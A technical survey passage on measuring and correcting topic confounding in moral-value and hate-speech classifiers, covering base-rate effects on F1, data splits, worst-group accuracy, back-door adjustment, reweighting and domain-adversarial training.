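When Liscio and colleagues trained BERT on the six subsets of the Twitter corpus other than #MeToo, its micro F1 was 75.7 on further tweets from those six and 54.3 on #MeToo. The source drop is 21 points, but the target drop is only 5, because BERT trained on #MeToo itself scored 59.4. When they held out the hate-speech subset instead, the source drop was negative, with a score of 71.1 on new tweets from the training subsets and 83.9 on hate speech. BERT trained on the hate-speech subset still did better, at 92.2.

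*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tests of how models handle data that differs from their training data, also recommends keeping the test data fixed. A fair comparison needs as much training data from the new domain as from the old ones, but researchers rarely have that much. The usual substitute is to replace part of the original training set with data from the new domain, keeping the set about the same size.

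Even when a classifier scores lower on a new event than one trained on that event, the gap doesn't prove that it relied on topic. The classifier trained on the new event can also learn that event's base rate, annotation habits and shortcuts, so its score may be too high a standard.

### The same classifier at two base rates

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of positive posts and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones. The table shows its results on two sets of 1,000 posts.

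| | Half the posts are positive | 5% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | 500 | 50 |
| Positive posts caught | 400 | 40 |
| Negative posts flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 89% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

F1 falls by almost half and accuracy rises, yet the classifier treats each kind of post exactly as before. With base rate π, recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*,

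F1 = 2π*r* / [π(1 + *r*) + (1 − π)*f*].

At the 0.7% base rate that Tonneau and colleagues found for hate speech in *HateDay*, this classifier would have an F1 of 0.10.

Researchers can also use the formula to make a simple correction. They can measure *r* and *f* separately on each topic, then calculate F1 for both topics at the same π. If the gap disappears, the difference in base rates caused it.

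But matching the base rate doesn't make the negative posts equally difficult. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues looked at the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest in each language or country. On average, 32% of them were offensive but not hateful. A test set with the same share of hate but fewer offensive, non-hateful tweets would have been easier.

Reporting *r* and *f* themselves also helps, since different mistakes can produce the same F1. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko removed harmless Wikipedia comments at random until the two labels were equally common, detections and false alarms both rose, but macro F1 barely changed, from 0.899 to 0.896.

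### When the threshold is at fault

A classifier may rank posts on the new topic well but give them all lower scores, so it misses many positives at the old threshold. If recall falls while the AUC within each topic stays stable, that points to this cause.

Biswas tested prompt injection detectors by setting each threshold on ordinary harmless prompts and keeping it fixed across four other test conditions. A researcher can then reset the threshold on harmless texts from the new domain and measure how much of the lost recall returns.

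Biswas also averaged 1 − *p* over the missed attacks, where *p* is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. The result was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and condition, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught these attacks. But an attack with a score near zero can still score higher than most harmless texts, so recall at the reset threshold is the more decisive test.

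### Separating topic from definition

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's results for one classifier help separate the effect of topic from the effect of label definition. They trained the classifier on toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments, then sorted tweets from other datasets by label and topic. The table gives the percentage of tweets in each group that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Tweets | General topics | Swearing and often-targeted groups | Topics resembling Wikipedia business |
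|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94 | 96 | 91 |
| Hateful | 65 | 62 | 43 |
| Sexist | 29 | 26 | 17 |
| Racist | 37 | 36 | 20 |
| Harmless | 95 | 97 | 99 |

Among tweets on general topics, the classifier caught 94% of the abusive ones but only 29% of the sexist ones. The Wikipedia annotators' focus on rudeness can explain that gap more easily than topic can. The comparison is imperfect because the abusive and sexist tweets come from different datasets, and the abusive ones are often more explicit.

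The definition is the same within each row. The classifier catches 65% of hateful tweets on general topics but only 43% on topics resembling Wikipedia business, while its accuracy on harmless tweets rises from 95% to 99%. It seems to give lower scores to all tweets on those topics, as we would expect if it had learned that such topics are usually harmless. The hateful tweets there may also be subtler.

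To separate the effect of topic from that of labelling, one team could relabel several hundred posts from each dataset under a single guideline, without being told which dataset each post came from. If the drop shrinks with the new labels, differences in definition or annotation caused part of it. Relabelling doesn't remove differences in style between platforms, such as Wikipedia and Twitter, so controlling for platform requires a separate comparison, such as one between two topics on Twitter.

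### Minimal pairs

The experiment proposed in the previous section tests for reliance on topic with minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the feature under test. Each pair places the same moral claim in posts on different subjects. If neither the classifier's scores nor the human labels change within a pair, but the classifier still misses harm in real protest posts, it may not have learned how people express harm in those posts.

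The reverse pair keeps the topic and changes the moral content. It is needed because a classifier that gives every text the same score would pass the first test.

Minimal pairs can also show whether a classifier uses a suspicious pattern or the pattern merely occurs with the label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They had one language model remove suspicious patterns from texts while preserving their meaning, and another check the results. Of ten patterns associated with a label, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. The test did not show that either model used one of the patterns, although it multiplied the odds of a label by 10 in the training data.

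People need to check the edits. When Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. An edit can also change more than researchers intend. Some of theirs removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of any one pattern.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a filter for harmful prompts, shows how a paired design can introduce a new shortcut. Its training data pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that keep the topic and, where possible, the dangerous-sounding vocabulary. Each harmless prompt also names four to six real laws, cases, agencies or similar references, takes the viewpoint of a defender or scholar, and ends by ruling out operational detail. A filter could tell the harmless prompts from the harmful ones by that ending alone, although the paper says that matching the topic and vocabulary leaves intent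 as the only thing the filter can use.

A test that uses pairs also needs both the harmful and the harmless example from each pair. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) treats a strong result on XSTest, which includes harmless questions about "killing" computer programs, as evidence that a filter relies less on keywords. A low false-alarm rate on those questions would not be enough, because a filter that never flags anything also has no false alarms.

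### Five ways to split the data

Each way of dividing texts into training and test sets imitates a different use of the classifier.

| Split | What it imitates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random | More posts about the same events | Shortcuts and near-copies appear on both sides |
| By event | A new event on a familiar platform | There are few events, and some are closely related |
| By dataset | A new source of text | Topic, platform and label definitions change together |
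| By category | A new kind of content, such as an unfamiliar type of attack | The test may be harder than normal use |
| By time | Future posts | Long-running events and active accounts fall on both sides of the cut |

Holding out whole events gives only one result per event. In the experiment by Liscio and colleagues, the target drop averaged 8 points of micro F1 over seven events. If those events were a random sample of possible events, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 5 to 12 points. For one new event, the corresponding range would run from a small gain to an 18-point loss. These ranges are rough because the seven training sets overlap and researchers chose the events deliberately. Adding thousands of tweets about the same events wouldn't narrow the ranges much.

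Small numbers of positives add further uncertainty. *HateDay* has 20,000 tweets from Kenya, but only 31 are hateful. If a detector caught about half of those, the 95% interval for its recall would be roughly 32% to 68%.

A held-out topic may also be less new than it appears. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) call this topic leakage in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*. Authorship verification is the task of telling whether two texts have the same author. Researchers often hold out topics so that a program can't rely on subject matter, but it still can if "restaurants" is in the training set and "cooking" is in the test set. Similarly, the probes in Fomin's study caught far fewer harmful requests when two similar datasets were both held out than when only one was.

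Sawatphol and colleagues reduce leakage by choosing topics that differ from one another. They represent each text as a list of numbers and average these lists within each topic. Starting with the topic least similar to the others, they repeatedly add the one with the lowest value of

leakage = average similarity × highest similarity,

where both terms compare it with the topics already chosen. Classifiers' rankings were more stable on the resulting test sets than on random selections of topics. A corpus of seven events has none to spare, but researchers can still hold out related ones together, such as All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter.

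They also use a simple check that would suit moral or abusive language. They mask common words, so that "The dogs and cats are running in the garden" becomes little more than "dogs", "cats", "running" and "garden", and train a program on what remains. This program should do badly on new topics. If it does well, topic information from the training data has probably leaked into the test. For moral language, researchers would also have to mask words that express moral judgement, because the program could otherwise do well by recognising those words.

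Near-copies can end up on both sides of any of these splits. Retweets and copied slogans may appear under two hashtags, and public attack datasets often share prompts. Researchers should remove near-copies before splitting the data. Keeping all posts by one author on the same side prevents a similar overlap, as WILDS does with the reviewers in its Amazon data.

When data is split by time, it helps to leave a gap between the training and test periods. In one WILDS task, models train on satellite images from before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 onward, with the years between used for choosing a model. A gap of a few weeks might be enough for tweets about a short-lived event, but not for tweets about an election campaign.

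### Worst-group scores

Average accuracy can hide a failure on one combination of topic and label. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any such combination. In the earlier example, a classifier that answers "harm" for every protest post and "no harm" for every storm post has an overall accuracy of 75%. Its accuracy is 100% on protest posts labeled "harm" and storm posts labeled "no harm", and 0% on the other two groups. The worst-group accuracy is therefore 0%, which reveals the shortcut.

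Koh and colleagues made this kind of score a standard test for toxicity classifiers in 2020. Their CivilComments task contains 448,000 comments on news articles, with different articles in the training and test sets. The classifier has to judge whether each comment is toxic. Comments are also labeled for whether they mention any of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. Each identity has a toxic and a non-toxic group, which makes 16 groups. A standard classifier was right on 92.2% of all comments but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. A training method that concentrates on the worst group raised that group's accuracy to 70.0%.

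Later classifiers have the same weakness. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava reported worst-group accuracies of 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa with ordinary training. Retraining only the final layer on balanced groups raised both to about 72%, while BERT's overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. They found the groups automatically, using short rules written by a language model, and recovered six of the eight identities without the identity labels. But their method can't find topic shortcuts, because its rules describe surface patterns, not what a text is about.

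Another successor, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), tests whether any subgroup has a large change in performance, without fixing the subgroups in advance. It then tests which variables might explain the change.

Scores are comparable only if they are computed on the same groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses a version of CivilComments that divides comments into four groups by whether they mention any of the identities and whether they are toxic. Combining the identities can hide a classifier's failure on just one of them.

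Small groups can also make the lowest score misleading. If 16 separate groups of 100 posts all had a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 73%. Worst-group tests also usually cover groups that were in the training data, so a good result is weak evidence of how a classifier will do on new topics. *Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of training methods, found almost no improvement over ordinary training when the test included groups missing from the training data.

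### Choosing a model without the test topic

Researchers usually train many versions of a classifier with different settings and keep the best. If they choose the version that does best on the held-out topic, that topic is no longer held out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, do not accept this as a valid way to compare methods and describe two alternatives.

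The simpler method for choosing between versions of a classifier sets aside some texts from every training topic and picks the version that does best on them. This assumes that the new topic resembles the old ones, so it can favour a version that relies on shortcuts. The other method holds out each training topic in turn. To prepare for a test on Hurricane Sandy, researchers would train each version six times, leaving out a different one of the other six subsets each time. They would keep the settings with the best average score on the omitted subsets and retrain on all six. This assumes that the old and new topics come from the same broader population.

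The method of choosing a model can matter as much as the training method. *Change is Hard* compared several ways of choosing with an ideal choice based on worst-group accuracy in the test set. Compared with that ideal, choosing by overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 10.2 points. Choosing by accuracy on the worst-performing label lowered it by only 2.4 points and doesn't require anyone to mark the topic of each text.

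Chance can also affect the size of a drop. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits, and trained 45,900 networks in all. Few researchers have the resources to do that, but repeating only the final training run misses the chance variation that comes from choosing the settings.

### A short protocol

1. Decide what the classifier is for, such as labelling posts about future protests on one platform, and choose the split that imitates that use.
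2. Remove near-copies, keep each author's posts on one side, and hold out related topics together.
3. Choose all settings and the threshold using only the training topics, then run the held-out test once for each topic.
4. Report recall, false alarm rate and AUC for each topic, with intervals and the number of positive posts. Calculate F1 at a common base rate.
5. Train a second classifier on a set of the same size that includes some of the new topic, and test both on the same remaining posts.
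6. Reset the threshold on the new topic and record how much of the drop disappears.
7. Have one team relabel a few hundred posts from both the old and new topics without knowing the original labels.
8. Write minimal pairs that change the topic or the moral content, have people label both versions, and compare changes in the classifier's scores with changes in the human labels.

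## Can adjusting for the topic correct a classifier?

If researchers recorded the topic of each training text, they can correct a classifier for topic without collecting more texts. The best-known method is back-door adjustment, which comes from causal inference. Epidemiologists and social scientists use it when a confounder affects both of the variables they study. In tests, it has made classifiers more robust to large changes in the link between a known confounder and the label, though it usually lowered their accuracy slightly. However, hashtag collections violate one of its assumptions, and it isn't guaranteed to work on a new event.

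### The formula, with two events

The method has two steps. Researchers first train a classifier with the topic as an extra input, so that it estimates p(y | x, z), the probability of label y given text x and topic z. To score a new text, they calculate this probability once for every topic, whatever the text is really about, and take a weighted average:

p_adjusted(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z),

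where p(z) is the topic's share of the training texts.

An ordinary classifier in effect uses the same sum, but with p(z | x), the probability of the topic given the text, in place of p(z). The word "Sandy" makes it almost certain that a post is about the storm, so the score depends heavily on how common harm is in storm posts. With p(z), the weight of each topic doesn't depend on the post's wording.

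In the earlier example, 60% of the 1,000 protest posts and 10% of the 1,000 storm posts express harm. Suppose the word "suffering" occurs in 50% of harm posts and 10% of other posts within each event.

| Event | Posts with the word | Of these, harm | Posts without the word | Of these, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 340 | 300 (0.88) | 660 | 300 (0.45) |
| Storm | 140 | 50 (0.36) | 860 | 50 (0.06) |

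The 340 protest posts with the word are half of the 600 harm posts and a tenth of the other 400. A classifier that can recognise the event gives a post with "suffering" a 0.88 chance of harm if it is about the protest and 0.36 if it is about the storm. Each event supplies half of the posts, so the adjusted scores are

with the word: 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.62,

without the word: 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.26.

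Both scores now apply to either event. If the classifier flags every post that scores above 0.5, adjustment lowers its accuracy from 78% to 76% as long as the rates of harm stay the same. If the two events swap rates, accuracy falls to 63% without adjustment and stays at 76% with it.

In this example, adjustment doesn't make the classifier better at finding harm within an event. Both versions rank posts with "suffering" above posts without it, so the AUC within each event is 0.70 before and after. The adjusted scores are also no longer good estimates of how common harm is. They average 0.38 for the protest and 0.31 for the storm, while the true shares are 60% and 10%.

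### Adjusting a classifier that reads thousands of words

Landeiro and Culotta adapted the formula to text in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016). They used logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text, with a penalty on large weights. They added two columns to the data, one for each value of the confounder. These columns account for the part of the label that the confounder predicts, so the words associated with the confounder get smaller weights. For a stronger adjustment, they entered a 10 in the relevant column instead of a 1. A small weight on that column then has a large effect and incurs little penalty.

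One of their tasks was to predict whether a Twitter user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. From 6,000 users, they drew training and test sets in which anywhere from 10% to 90% of the men were New Yorkers, while keeping the overall shares of men and New Yorkers fixed. In the worst cases, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 85% to 60%. In one of these cases, adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. When the link between gender and city was the same in training and testing, strong adjustment lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points at most.

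As intended, adjustment reduced the weights of words associated with gender, such as "makeup" and "bestie", almost to zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their weight. It also corrected the weights of some words that were associated with the wrong city. A word can seem to indicate New York in the pooled data but indicate Los Angeles among men and women separately, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

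A later experiment is closer to the problem of hashtag collections because its confounder is a topic and the shift occurred naturally. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with topic (healthcare or anything else) as the confounder. They trained on four-week periods in late 2013 and tested on other members' tweets from 2014 to 2016. When the correlation between party and topic had changed by 0.4, the largest shift, the ordinary classifier's F1 had fallen from 0.785 to 0.64, and the adjusted classifier scored about 8 points higher.

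Adjusting for the wrong variable can do harm. In a simple linear model, leaving out a confounder distorts a word's weight by

β₂ × δ₁,

where β₂ is the strength of the link between the confounder and the label, and δ₁ the strength of its link with the word. If either is near zero, there is little to correct. Landeiro and Culotta found an example in Yelp reviews, where adjusting for whether a business sold food improved F1 by up to 20%, but adjusting for the reviewer's gender slightly lowered it. The reviews revealed little about gender, so the gender columns mostly added noise. Event names are at the other extreme, since they are closely tied to the wording of the posts.

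### When nobody recorded the topic

Researchers who lack a record of the confounder can train a second classifier to guess it, but that classifier's mistakes weaken the adjustment. In a 2017 experiment, Landeiro and Culotta found that adjustment raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85 when they knew every user's gender. The gain shrank as they deliberately mislabelled the gender of more users. Errors in the confounder make its correlation with the label look weaker than it is, so the adjustment removes too little of the confounder's effect.

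Their remedy is to estimate the true correlation *r* from the observed one, *r*′:

*r* = *r*′ √(1 + *V*ₑ/*V*_z),

where *V*ₑ is the variance of the errors in the guessed confounder and *V*_z the variance of the confounder itself. They then change some of the guesses until the correlation in the training data matches the estimate. With a gender classifier that had an F1 of 0.78, this improved the city classifier by 10 to 15 points of F1 in the most extreme shifts, almost as much as knowing the true genders. When the gender classifier's F1 fell below about 0.65, the correction did worse than using the raw guesses. A simpler option, discarding users whose gender was uncertain, helped only slightly.

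Hashtag collections usually record the event, so this problem arises mainly within an event. In the citywide Baltimore tweets, for example, a researcher would have to guess which posts are about the protest. These guesses may also be more accurate for moral tweets, because those are more likely to name the protest. The formula doesn't account for errors that depend on the label.

### Two hospitals, and two sources of hate speech

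Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine notes from different institutions. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) used 4,405 notes on the social history of pain patients at the University of Washington and intensive care patients in the MIMIC-III database. The task was to detect drug abuse, which 41% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes mention. As with hashtag collections, this gap probably reflects how people selected the notes more than a real difference between the places.

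The researchers created confounding shift by choosing which notes to include. Every training set had 2,000 notes, with drug abuse in 50% of those from Washington and 20% of those from MIMIC. They describe this link by the ratio

α = P(drug abuse | MIMIC) / P(drug abuse | Washington),

which is 0.4 in training. They then drew test sets of 500 notes with values of α up to 10, and varied the share of notes from each source. Within each of the 1,287 combinations, only the link between source and label changed between training and testing.

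When drug abuse became much more common in the MIMIC notes, adjustment raised average precision by 0.02 to 0.04 for the classifier that used the words present in each note. The gain was 0.04 to 0.06 for the classifier that used embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. When α fell below 0.4, adjustment made the results worse by 0.01 to 0.02. A lower α means that the training link had grown stronger in the same direction, so a classifier gained from using the source as a clue. Adjustment therefore helps when the link weakens or reverses, but makes results slightly worse when the link holds or strengthens.

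Ding and colleagues repeated the test on hate speech, using two sources. The first was a set of posts that annotators wrote or edited for research, 46% of them hateful. The second was a white supremacist forum, where 12% of the labelled sentences were hateful. The table shows the slope of average precision against the logarithm of α, for data in which 44% of the texts were hateful. A slope of zero would mean that the shift had no effect.

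| How the classifier represents text | Slope without adjustment | Slope with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Words present | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −0.040 | −0.021 |

Adjustment removed nearly all of the slope for the word-based classifier but only about half for the largest language model. Although the word-based classifier was steadier, its average precision was well below that of the others. All of these classifiers were logistic regressions on fixed embeddings, so the results don't show how adjustment would work on a language model fine-tuned end to end.

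### Balancing, reweighting and matching

Researchers can also remove the link between event and label from the training data instead of adjusting the predictions. The simplest way is to balance the groups by discarding posts. In the two-event example, the smallest group is the 100 storm posts that express harm, so a balanced set has 100 posts from each of the four combinations of event and label. The event then no longer predicts the label, but balancing discards 1,600 of the 2,000 posts.

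Whether balancing is worthwhile depends on how uneven the data is. In the Twitter location test, Landeiro and Culotta found that balancing worked about as well as strong adjustment under large shifts. On film reviews, where the confounder was whether the film was horror, balancing did about ten points worse than the other methods. Only 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so balancing left little training data.

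Reweighting keeps every post but changes how much its errors count in training. The usual weight is

w = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z),

the share a combination of label and topic would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual share. A storm post that expresses harm gets a weight of 0.35 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 3.5, while a protest post that does gets 0.58. After weighting, harm makes up 35% of each event. The 100 harm posts about the storm now count as much as 350, so any labelling mistakes among them count more too.

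These problems become severe in the Twitter corpus. Only 4 tweets in its hate-speech subset have the fairness label. To balance this label across all seven subsets, researchers would have to cut the corpus from about 35,000 tweets to 56. If they reweighted instead, each of those 4 tweets would count about 80 times. Leaving out the hate-speech subset would allow a balanced set of 1,596 tweets, because the next smallest group has 133.

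Matching adjusts for topic by pairing each positive text with a negative one on the same topic and training the classifier to rank the positive text higher. A word that occurs in every post about an event appears in both texts, so it can't help the classifier tell them apart. But Landeiro and Culotta found that under large shifts on the Twitter task, matching did about as badly as no adjustment and scored roughly 20 points below strong adjustment.

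The methods also produce different scores because they assume different base rates. In the example, a post with "suffering" scores 0.62 after back-door adjustment, 0.73 after reweighting and 0.83 after balancing. All three methods rank the posts in the same order, but a researcher has to set the cut-off after choosing the method.

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared 19 training methods, including back-door adjustment, on medical notes, online comments and other texts. They conclude that balancing the training data to remove the correlation between source and label is still a strong baseline.

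### Why hashtags break the assumptions

Each of these corrections requires examples of both labels in every topic. Most of the datasets in Fomin's collection of prompts don't meet this condition. For example, researchers can't estimate what an attack would look like in the Enron emails, because none of those emails is an attack.

Landeiro and Culotta tested such a case by using speeches from the Canadian Parliament to predict whether a speaker was Liberal or Conservative. The confounder was whether the speaker's party was in government. In the training data, all the Liberals were in government and all the Conservatives were in opposition, while in the test data the parties had changed places. The classifiers needed new data that broke the old pairing to recover, and the researchers supplied it by adding speakers from the later parliament to the training set a few at a time. With five added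 speakers, balancing beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. After 58, strong adjustment did best.

Back-door adjustment also requires overlap, which means that any text to be scored could have come from any of the topics:

P(z | x) > 0 for every topic z.

"Suffering" satisfies this condition because people use it in posts about both events, but "#Sandy" does not. Adjusting the score of a post with that hashtag requires the probability that the same post would express harm if it were about the Baltimore protests, and no such post exists. Any collection made by hashtag search has this problem.

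Logistic regression still produces a number, but the number depends on the penalty as well as the data. Suppose every storm post contains "Sandy" and every protest post contains "FreddieGray". These two words carry exactly the same information as the two event columns, so any division of weight between words and columns fits the training posts equally well. The penalty settles the matter. If each event has *k* such words and the researcher enters the value *v* in the event columns, the words keep this share of the difference between the events:

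*k* / (*k* + *v*²).

With one word per event and *v* = 1, the words keep half of the difference, so the classifier is still confounded. With *v* = 10, they keep about 1%, which helps explain why strong adjustment did so much better than the default in the Twitter test. But with 100 such words per event, they keep half even at *v* = 10. This may be one reason why adjustment worked less well on Llama 2, whose embeddings have 4,096 to 8,192 numbers that could all carry traces of the source. Ding and colleagues used *v* = 10 throughout and note that the best value may differ between models.

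If a word such as "flooded" occurs in only some of the storm posts, the classifier can learn from them that it goes with concern about harm, but not whether it would mean the same in a protest post. The standard version of the method assumes that every word means the same across topics, because it gives each word one weight for all of them. That would be wrong for a word like "defiance" if its moral meaning varies between events. A separate weight for each event would solve this, but only for words that occur often enough in each event's posts.

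Researchers could try to restore overlap by masking the words that reveal the topic. A similar problem arises in causal studies of text when part of a document reveals which treatment it received. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) masks that part before the analysis. For fine-tuned language models, it replaces the words instead of deleting them, because deletion would destroy the sentence structure. With hashtag data, masking the hashtag alone would not be enough, because other words also reveal the topic, and some of them carry moral meaning.

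### A new event has no place in the sum

The formula averages over the events in the training data, so it can score a post about a new event, but the score may be wrong. Suppose a new protest has harm in 10% of its posts, and "suffering" is as informative as before. The adjusted scores would average 0.31, about three times the true share. An unadjusted classifier that recognised the posts as being about a protest would average 0.51. Adjustment reduces the error here, but it can't supply the new event's base rate or weights for names and slogans that were not in the training data.

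In the theory behind the method, Tan and colleagues prove that a classifier whose predictions don't change with the confounder keeps the same average error when the link between source and label changes, provided that the overall share of each label stays the same. They also assume that the same sources appear in training and testing. But moral classifiers usually have to deal with new events, where both the source and the overall share of each label may change.

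### Recent tests on harmful content

Recent studies have adjusted classifiers of hate speech and toxic comments for a known confounder, but there seems to be little such work on moral values. In *When Prompts Interact*, Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) kept a language model's weights fixed and steered it with learned prompts, which are lists of numbers placed before a text. They trained one prompt to detect hate or toxicity, calculated how it would have to change to detect the confounder, and used that change to cancel the confounder's influence.

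Sheng and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on data in which the label was five times as common in one group as in the other, then reversed the ratio for the test. The method's average precision on hate speech was 0.66, compared with 0.45 for a simpler version that trained the two prompts separately. On news comments, where the confounder was whether a comment mentioned Black people, the method scored 0.79 and the simpler version 0.53. When the label was instead more common in the other group during training, the gains were only 0.04 and 0.05. In a further test on hate speech and medical notes, an 8-billion-parameter model did well with both versions, and the method had no advantage. The researchers did not compare the method with back-door adjustment.

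*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) treats the context of a post as an unrecorded confounder and tries to remove its influence with adversarial training. The nearest equivalent for moral values is Huang and colleagues' instance weighting, which gives more weight to tweets that resemble those from the new event but doesn't remove the association between event and label.

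In the studies of hate speech and toxicity that recorded a confounder, it was either the source dataset or a mention of race, and it had only two values. A test on moral values would need to handle several events at once. Researchers could run this test without labelling anything new, because the Twitter corpus already includes each tweet's event and moral labels.

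## Can a model be trained to ignore the topic?

Back-door adjustment lets a classifier learn the topic and then averages over it. Other methods try to keep the classifier from learning the topic. The best known is domain-adversarial training, which penalises a model if the event or dataset a text came from can be predicted from the model's internal representation of the text. In published tests, such methods have often improved results on new events or datasets, but usually only slightly, and they have sometimes made results worse. They work least well when a label occurs almost entirely in one event, because removing information about the event then also removes information about the label.

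### A second classifier that guesses the source

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built a network with three parts. A feature extractor turns a text into a list of numbers. A label predictor guesses the label from those numbers, and a domain classifier guesses from the same numbers which domain the text came from. Researchers often call the domain classifier the adversary, because the feature extractor trains against it. The network trains on labelled texts from an old domain and unlabelled texts from the new one, and the feature extractor minimises

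E = L_label − λ L_domain,

where L_label is the error on the labels, L_domain is the domain classifier's error and λ sets how much the second counts. The domain classifier learns to make L_domain small while the feature extractor learns to make it large.

Ordinary training software can only minimise, so Ganin and colleagues insert a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the numbers forward unchanged. When the training procedure sends the gradient back (the rate at which the error changes with each weight), the layer flips its sign. Each weight θ in the feature extractor then changes by the rule

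θ ← θ − μ(g_label − λ g_domain),

where μ is the step size and the two g's are the gradients of the two errors.

Suppose a larger weight on "Sandy" reduces the label error at a rate of 0.2 and the domain error at a rate of 0.5, so the gradients are −0.2 and −0.5. With λ = 1, the bracket is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the weight shrinks. With λ = 0.1, the bracket is −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15, so the weight still grows, but more slowly than without the adversary. A weak adversary may therefore leave the shortcut in place.

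The method is based on a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Under the theorem, the error on the new domain is at most the sum of three quantities (plus terms for sample size): the error on the old domain, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. Adversarial training reduces the second quantity. The third is large if a word such as "defiance" is praise in one event and criticism in another, and the training can't measure it because the texts from the new domain have no labels.

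### Fake news and native languages

*EANN* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that classifies social media posts with pictures as real or fake news. A second classifier, the adversary, guesses which training event each post is about, and the program is trained to make those events indistinguishable. This training requires no posts from the new event. On events absent from training, the adversary raised accuracy from 64.8% to 71.5% on Twitter and from 79.5% to 82.7% on Weibo, a Chinese platform. The paper gives the Twitter improvement over the best rival program as 10.3%, but that is the relative gain over its own version without the adversary. The rival scored 66.4%, so the relative gain over it was 7.7%.

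The Weibo data has a confounder that this adversary doesn't address. The real news came from authoritative sources such as the Xinhua News Agency, and the fake news came from Weibo's system for debunking rumours. A classifier that recognised the style of a news agency would do well on new events too, because the test posts come from the same two sources.

Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, worked with texts that had no topic labels. Their classifier identified the native language of people writing in English, and it tended to predict Swedish when a text mentioned Sweden. They scored each word by how strongly it was associated with one language and used the scores to estimate a mix of topics for each text. The adversary predicted this mix, and the main network learned a representation from which the adversary could only give every topic the same probability.

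At first this didn't work. After each round the adversary could no longer predict the topics, but once retrained it could, because the network had stored them in another form instead of discarding them. Kumar and colleagues therefore kept a pool of earlier adversaries and trained against a randomly chosen one at each step. The table shows accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score about 9 on the essays and 10 on Reddit.

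| Training method | Essays, familiar questions | Essays, new question | Reddit, forums about Europe | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7 | 13.6 | 22.5 | 15.7 |
| Pool of adversaries | 61.9 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 22.9 |

Compared with ordinary training, the pool of adversaries scored 2 points higher on new essay questions but almost 3 points lower on unfamiliar Reddit forums. The loss is easy to miss because the paper compares its Reddit result mainly with those of other adversarial methods, which did worse. Gradient reversal made the essay classifier almost useless. Kumar and colleagues found the method unstable and sensitive to its settings, and they think it suits a simple category better than a mix of topics.

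The adversarial classifier relied less on country names. When the researchers masked the 20 words most associated with each language, accuracy on the other Reddit forums fell from 25.7 to 21.0 for the ordinary classifier, but only from 22.9 to 21.6 for the adversarial one. The adversarial classifier still did worse on unmasked text, because people mention their own country in many forums, so its name remained a useful clue. Making a classifier less dependent on topic doesn't necessarily make it more accurate on new topics.

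Their way of finding topics would also be risky for moral language because it treats any word that strongly predicts a label as a topic word. For care, those words would probably include "pray" and "suffering" as well as "Sandy", and adversarial training would push the model to ignore all three.

### DAMF and four moral datasets

Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman applied adversarial training to moral values in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*. Their model, DAMF, trains on several datasets at once. They used 18,991 tweets from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, 2,430 tweets about COVID-19, 1,849 tweets by members of the US Congress and 35,985 passages from news articles. They stripped hashtags and web links from every text, which removes the most obvious signs of an event.

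DAMF starts from BERT. Each training batch contains labelled texts from the training datasets and unlabelled texts from the dataset on which the researchers will test it. The model minimises

L = L_moral − λ_D L_domain + λ_rec L_rec + λ_trans L_trans.

The first two terms are the label error and the adversary's error. The last two keep the representation close to BERT's original one, so the adversary doesn't remove useful information. Training runs for 15 rounds without the adversary and then up to 45 with it.

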